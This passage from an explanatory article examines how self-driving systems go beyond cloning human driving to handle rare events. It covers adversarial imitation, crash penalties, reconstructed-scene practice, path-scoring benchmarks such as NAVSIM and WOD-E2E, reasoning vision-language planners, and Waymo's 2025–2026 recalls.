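The car also recovers from its own errors more because of the planner than because of the costs. DriveIRL's candidates all lead back to the route, so the car tends to return to its lane however the network scores them, and Phan-Minh and colleagues say that this makes data augmentation less critical. Still, when they trained without random shifts to the car's starting position, heading and speed, the safety score fell from 0.925 to 0.850. A learned cost function can also be unreliable in states that its training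 examples don't cover.

A new road contains familiar things in a new arrangement, but a new kind of event is harder to handle because the features may not represent it. DriveIRL's safety driver had to take over whenever the car needed to give way to an emergency vehicle. The network's inputs represent an ambulance with its siren on as a road user with a position and a speed, like any other, so no set of weights on those inputs can make the car treat it differently from a van. Even with a feature for sirens, the car could not pull over to the kerb, because the generator proposes only trajectories that follow the route.

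More demonstrations can't fill such a gap. As with the potholes in the previous section, recordings of drivers pulling over for ambulances would only distort the weights on the features the program does measure.

Learning features from raw sensor data, as Wulfmeier's cost maps do, removes the need to think of every feature in advance, but it brings back the need for examples. A network can learn to respond to sirens only if sirens occur in the recordings. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* lists unstable training, heavy computation, poor interpretability and the demand for data among IRL's current problems. Wu and colleagues' six-minute fit of four interpretable weights largely avoids these problems, but only by leaving out everything those weights can't express.

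Careful drivers never demonstrate collisions. Huang and colleagues set the collision weight by hand, at −10 on their reward scale, and found that this gave more accurate predictions than calculating the weight automatically.

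## What do current driving systems add to cloning for rare situations?

Most current systems begin with cloning and then add something that recordings of good driving lack: practice in a simulator, a penalty for crashing, scores for paths that nobody drove, or general knowledge learned from text and images.

### A reward for passing as human

Many inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods must solve a full reinforcement-learning problem each time they adjust the costs, and they produce a cost function, not a policy. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) looked for a way to learn a policy without first recovering a cost function.

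They described a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often it meets each situation and takes each action there, with later moments counting for less. Maximum-entropy IRL matches the driver's averages on a few chosen features. Ho and Ermon proved that if the cost function can take any form at all, IRL followed by reinforcement learning gives a policy with exactly the driver's occupancy measure. One can therefore train the policy to match the measure directly. An exact match would be useless in practice, because a finite recording leaves out almost every possible situation and the policy would have to avoid them all. Their method accepts a close match, which a second network judges:

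1. The policy drives in a simulator, and a program records the situations it meets and its actions.
2. The second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these records from human ones.
3. The policy receives a reward for each action that the discriminator takes for human, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more.
4. The steps repeat with the adjusted policy.

The reward for action $a$ in situation $s$ is

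$$\tilde r(s,a)=-\ln\big(1-D(s,a)\big)$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human produced the pair. An estimate of 0.1 earns 0.11, and an estimate of 0.9 earns 2.30. A car that drifts towards the verge therefore earns little, and reinforcement learning discourages the steering that took it there.

Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, applied the method to 45 minutes of recordings from each of two Californian highways. They ran every policy 20 times in each of 1,000 ten-second scenes. Cloning predicted the human drivers best for about the first two seconds, and then its errors accumulated. The adversarial policies collided and left the road less often than the cloned ones, and changed lanes about as often as people do. But on straight stretches the best of them alternated between slight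 left and slight right turns, so its jerk was unlike a human driver's.

The collision figures are probably too high for all the policies. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and could react only by emergency braking. Even a hand-written controller designed not to crash collided about as often as the best adversarial policy.

### A penalty for crashing

A driver who scrapes a parked car may look almost exactly like one who just misses it, so a reward for resembling human drivers says little about small collisions. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study from Waymo and Google, gave the policy an explicit penalty and kept cloning as a second aim. Training maximises

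$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ln\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first part is the total reward $R$ that the policy $\pi$ collects while driving in simulation, with later rewards reduced by the factor $\gamma$. The second is the cloning objective on the recordings $\mathcal{D}$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Both parts guide the policy in situations the recordings cover, but only the reward guides it elsewhere.

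The reward has only two terms. The first is zero while the car stays at least a metre from everything else and falls by 1 for each metre closer, so passing 40 centimetres from a van scores −0.6. The second is zero while the car is at least a metre inside the road's edge and falls to −2 a metre outside it. The system learns comfort, progress and traffic rules only through imitation.

The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles (160,000 km) of driving in San Francisco, split into ten-second segments. A separate classifier estimated how likely a Waymo planner was to have a collision or near miss in each segment, and the researchers ranked the segments by this estimate of difficulty. The table shows how often policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments hit something or left the road.

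| Training method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning with reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method failed less than half as often as cloning. The 38% reduction that the paper highlights is relative to adversarial imitation. Across all segments, the combined method did no better than adversarial imitation, so its advantage is in the difficult cases. It also depended less on the amount of data. When trained only on the hardest 1% of segments, cloning failed in 7.66% of the hardest tests and the combined method in 3.61%.

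Part of the gain may come from driving less far, since the combined policy covered only 88% of the human's distance. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the missing distance without greatly reducing safety. The traffic also repeated its recorded movements, which penalises any policy that drives differently from the original car. The researchers examined 40 failures of the combined method, and in 15 of them another vehicle ran into the car because the car was no longer where the recorded one had been.

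### Practice in reconstructed streets

Lu and colleagues' policies received a list of nearby objects, so their simulator did not need to draw anything. A policy that drives from camera images needs a realistic image after every move. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates these images with Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a cloud of soft-edged coloured blobs. A computer fits the blobs to recorded images and can then quickly draw the street from positions where no camera has been.

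RAD's network first cloned 2,000 hours of human driving. The researchers then reconstructed 4,305 recordings of dense, risky traffic and trained the network in 3,968 of them with reinforcement learning. The network lost reward for hitting a moving or fixed object, or for straying too far from the human's path or heading. Any of these ended the run, partly because the reconstructed images deteriorate afterwards. Between rounds of reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the network on further cloning steps to keep its driving human-like. They tested it in the other 337 reconstructions.

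| Practice steps per cloning step | Collision rate | Average distance from human path | Forward jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 22.9% | 0.238 m | 3.93 |
| 2 | 13.7% | 0.274 m | 4.54 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 0.257 m | 4.50 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.323 m | 5.29 |
| Practice only | 14.3% | 0.345 m | 4.20 |

The lowest collision rate, 8.9%, represents 30 collisions in 337 scenes, against 77 for cloning alone. The best of the other cloned planners, trained on the same demonstrations, had a rate of 27.0%. Gao and colleagues chose the four-to-one ratio by its results on these same scenes, so the 8.9% is somewhat optimistic. They also acknowledge that the other traffic does not react and that the reconstructions handle pedestrians and low light poorly. The reward contained no comfort term, and forward jerk was 14% higher than with cloning alone, so the cloning steps only partly preserved human smoothness.

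This kind of practice takes a lot of computation because, according to *OPTED* (2026), reinforcement learning needs a great many trial steps and each step needs new images. *OPTED* instead trains a teacher without images, which then corrects the camera-based policy in the states the policy reaches, much as in DAgger. In *DriveZero* (2026), the teacher starts from random weights and learns by reinforcement learning, without imitation, in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. Recordings supply the scenes and destinations, and some of the simulated vehicles react to the car. A camera-only policy then learns from the teacher. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) lets the policy practise in scenes generated by a neural network, and reports fewer collisions across 1,000 test scenes.

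*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence of which additions matter. It describes a system adapted from openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, that came third in NVIDIA's 2026 challenge for driving in reconstructed scenes, ahead of most entries built on much larger general-purpose models. The researchers froze the layers that process images and retrained the rest on the policy's own simulated drives, using a program with access to the map to show it how to steer back on course. Tests with parts removed showed that training on these corrections produced the gain. Imitating more human recordings had no measurable benefit or made the driving worse. To keep a safe distance, the system relied on openpilot's estimate of the vehicle ahead and a layer of hand-written speed rules.

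### Scoring paths that nobody drove

A recording labels one path as good and leaves the others unlabelled. If it also includes the positions of the road's edges and the other road users, a program can calculate a score for any path. NAVSIM, a widely used planning benchmark built from real recordings, does this. The planner proposes a path for the next four seconds, and a simulated car follows it while the traffic repeats its recorded movements. The score is

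$$S=s_{\text{NC}}\,s_{\text{DAC}}\;\frac{5s_{\text{EP}}+5s_{\text{TTC}}+2s_{\text{C}}}{12}$$

Each component lies between 0 and 1. The first two are for causing no collision (NC) and staying on the drivable area (DAC), and a zero in either makes the whole score zero. The others measure progress (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C). Here are invented values for a car that comes up behind a parked van:

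| Path | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits behind the van | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Passes with room to spare | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Passes with a sharp swerve | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Passes just ahead of an oncoming car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Passes by driving over the pavement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the human waited, cloning penalizes the other four paths by their distance from the recorded one, while the scores rank them by their consequences. A network can learn to predict these scores from camera images. While driving, it proposes many paths and follows the one with the highest predicted score. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) trains a planner on scored alternatives in this way, with separate outputs for the components of the score.

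The formula works like an IRL cost function with its sign reversed, but engineers chose the weights 5, 5 and 2, so the planner learns their view of good driving rather than the driver's. The planner also inherits the formula's gaps. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out that time to collision is hard to define for a flock of birds, that comfort should hardly count when a scooter falls over in front of the car, and that leaving the road may be the right way to avoid a crash.

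The newer version of NAVSIM adds scores for driving direction, traffic lights and lane keeping. According to *SimWAM* (2026), human drivers score 90.3 out of 100 on its standard test, losing most of their points on progress (87.4) and one of the comfort measures (90.1). The benchmark measures progress relative to a rule-based planner (*FlowR2A*, 2026), so a system could beat the human score by driving slightly faster without being any safer. The benchmark's developers later stopped penalising planners for violations that the human driver also committed, so scores from before and after that change are not comparable (*DriveFuture*, 2026).

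NAVSIM's harder test has a second stage to measure recovery, which a four-second plan from a human driver's position doesn't test. The full test starts with 450 real scenes and adds 5,462 continuations, which place the car in positions it might have reached and let the traffic react. The final score is the product of the two stages' results, so a good first plan can't make up for poor recovery.

### Models that give reasons

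Even with a good scoring rule, a planner may not recognise what is around it. A vision-language model has already learned what an ambulance or a police officer's raised hand is by training on huge collections of images and text. Waymo's EMMA, described by Xu and colleagues, builds on Google's Gemini and uses a single language model for planning, object detection and road layout.

*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) presents a model that writes down a reason before it plans. It receives images from two front cameras, produces a short explanation such as "slowing down because a pedestrian is crossing", and then outputs a path for about the next six seconds. The full dataset contains 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. For 700,000 video segments, people and automatic labelling programs wrote explanations that link a driving decision to its causes. These explanations may mention only what was visible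 at the time. Earlier datasets let labellers see the whole clip, and their explanations sometimes relied on later events.

Copying these explanations doesn't ensure that they are true or that the car acts on them. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning. For each scene the model produces several answers, and those that score above the group's average become more likely. The score has three parts:

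- Another AI model compares the explanation with the reference and grades it from 0 to 5.
- A rule-based program checks whether the path matches the explanation. If the model writes that it is stopping and the path keeps its speed, this part is 0, and otherwise it is 1.
- The path itself loses points for distance from the human's path, for collisions and for jerk.

NVIDIA compared versions of the model on difficult recorded scenes, measuring error as the average distance over six seconds between the human's path and the closest of six predicted paths. The error was 0.994 metres without explanations and 0.868 metres with them, a 13% reduction. A version that wrote only brief labels for its manoeuvres had an error of 0.928 metres, so simple labels brought about half of the improvement. This measure doesn't show which of the six paths the car would have followed.

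NVIDIA tested the model in closed loop on 75 reconstructed 20-second scenes with dense traffic. It left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that outputs only paths. The test covers 25 minutes of driving, so a few scenes could change these percentages considerably. The model also drove a real car in a city, taking 99 milliseconds for each decision. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in that time.

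### A test made of rare events

Xu and colleagues built the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving to test systems on events that are rare in ordinary datasets. From 6.4 million miles of driving, a program selected the 0.1% that met criteria such as animals on the road, cyclists losing control or people directing traffic. Human reviewers kept about 30% of these. The dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, 1,505 of them reserved for testing.

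Distance from one recorded path is a poor measure in such scenes, so trained raters scored three possible paths per scene from 0 to 10. They deducted points for danger, illegality, late reactions, unnecessary braking and inefficiency. A planner's path receives the raters' score $s$ for a nearby rated path, reduced if it lies too far away:

$$s\times 0.1^{\,\max(\rho-1,\,0)},\qquad \rho=\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

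Here $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the distances along and across the path, and the $\tau$ values are the tolerances. Five seconds ahead, at speeds above 40 km/h, the tolerances are 7.2 metres along the path and 1.8 metres across it. A path 1.5 metres to one side of a path rated 10 still scores 10, but the score falls to 7.7 at 2 metres and 3.2 at 2.7 metres. The test takes the best result across the three rated paths, averages the values at three and five seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

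Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, won the first competition on this dataset with a vision-language model. They trained it on 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare events, with captions from a larger model, and then used reinforcement learning on 479 rated scenes. The final model scored 7.99 on the test set, compared with 7.91 before reinforcement learning. On the validation set, where the raters' scores are public, they removed one ingredient at a time:

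| Version, before reinforcement learning | Validation score |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model without driving data | 5.59 |
| Japanese driving only | 7.74 |
| Without captions | 7.94 |
| Without the Japanese driving | 7.95 |
| Full training, writes its reasons while driving | 8.08 |
| Full training, outputs only the path | 8.12 |
| The recorded drives themselves | 8.13 |

Training with captions helped, but having the network write out its reasons while driving did not. This is some evidence that language mainly improves what the network learns to detect, although the Alpamayo results are evidence against this.

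A score of 8.12 against 8.13 is not parity with a human driver, because the recorded cars were partly driving themselves. The floor of 4 also hides how bad the worst plans were. The sideways tolerance of 1.8 metres is about the width of a car, enough to make the difference between passing a cyclist and hitting one. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) found that neither this score nor the average distance error reliably identified the plans that people judged unsafe.

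Newer systems have not moved far beyond this level. *NativeDrive* (November 2026) reported a test score of 7.86, the highest among the methods without reinforcement learning in its comparison, though slightly below Poutine's 7.91 at the same stage. Its validation score was 7.95, which is 0.18 below the recorded drives. Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps most when the reward is the benchmark's own score, as it was for Poutine. Training directly on that score makes the benchmark a less independent measure of driving.

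### Closed-loop scores near the ceiling

Bench2Drive tests driving systems in the CARLA simulator on 220 short routes with 44 kinds of event, such as merging, emergency braking and giving way. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. If a car finished its route but committed two infractions with factors of 0.6 and 0.7, it would score 42. The success rate is stricter because it counts only routes that the car finishes in time without any violation.

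The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lists driving scores of 78.8 for AutoVLA and 77.7 for ORION, two models that reason in words, with success rates of 58% and 55%. Both scores are far below the 97.7 that *ROSE-Drive* reached in November 2026. It puts a runtime layer around an existing driving model and uses current observations to choose which task the car should carry out. The layer raised the scores of three models, including SimLingo, by 7.75 to 13.34 points, so a good part of the recent progress comes from software around the network.

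Fail2Drive is a harder, related benchmark with 100 standard routes and 100 that contain rare events. Adding ROSE-Drive to the driving model AutoMoT raised its score there from 74.8 to 87.4 and its success rate from 64% to 89%. ROSE-Drive's developers had extended the layer specifically for Fail2Drive's conditions, so these figures are a weak guide to events that nobody prepared for. The score also rose on routes they had held back, from 79.5 to 91.8, but those routes came from the same benchmark.

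A high driving score is also weak evidence of comfort. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's comfort measure mostly rewards standing still. Across eight models, the measure had a correlation of 0.97 with the time the car spent stationary. Their corrected measure reduced the correlation to 0.06, and the apparent conflict between driving well and driving comfortably disappeared when they compared models at the same speed.

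### Robotaxis in closed lanes and beside school buses

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers on public roads, where they encounter rare events. In late 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software because some had driven past stopped school buses. Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that violations continued after the update. On 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said every car had the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

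Roadworks caused a second series of failures. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, describes a June recall after several cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. The state's motor vehicle department said that three of them had separately entered construction zones near Burlingame, and that another had tried to get past a police car deliberately slowing traffic. The department called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

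Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, one for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving, and one for cars that don't stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the company's whole driverless fleet. Waymo described the recalls as a standard part of its approach to safety and said nobody had reported a collision or injury involving the closed lanes.

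These failures don't show that a learned planner was to blame, since an outdated map, a missed traffic cone or a hand-written rule could each send a car into a closed lane. The incident counts also don't give a failure rate, which would require knowing how many closures and school buses the cars handled correctly. But Xu and colleagues at Waymo had already listed road closures and uniformed people directing traffic among their categories of rare events in 2025, a year before the company recalled its fleet over both.
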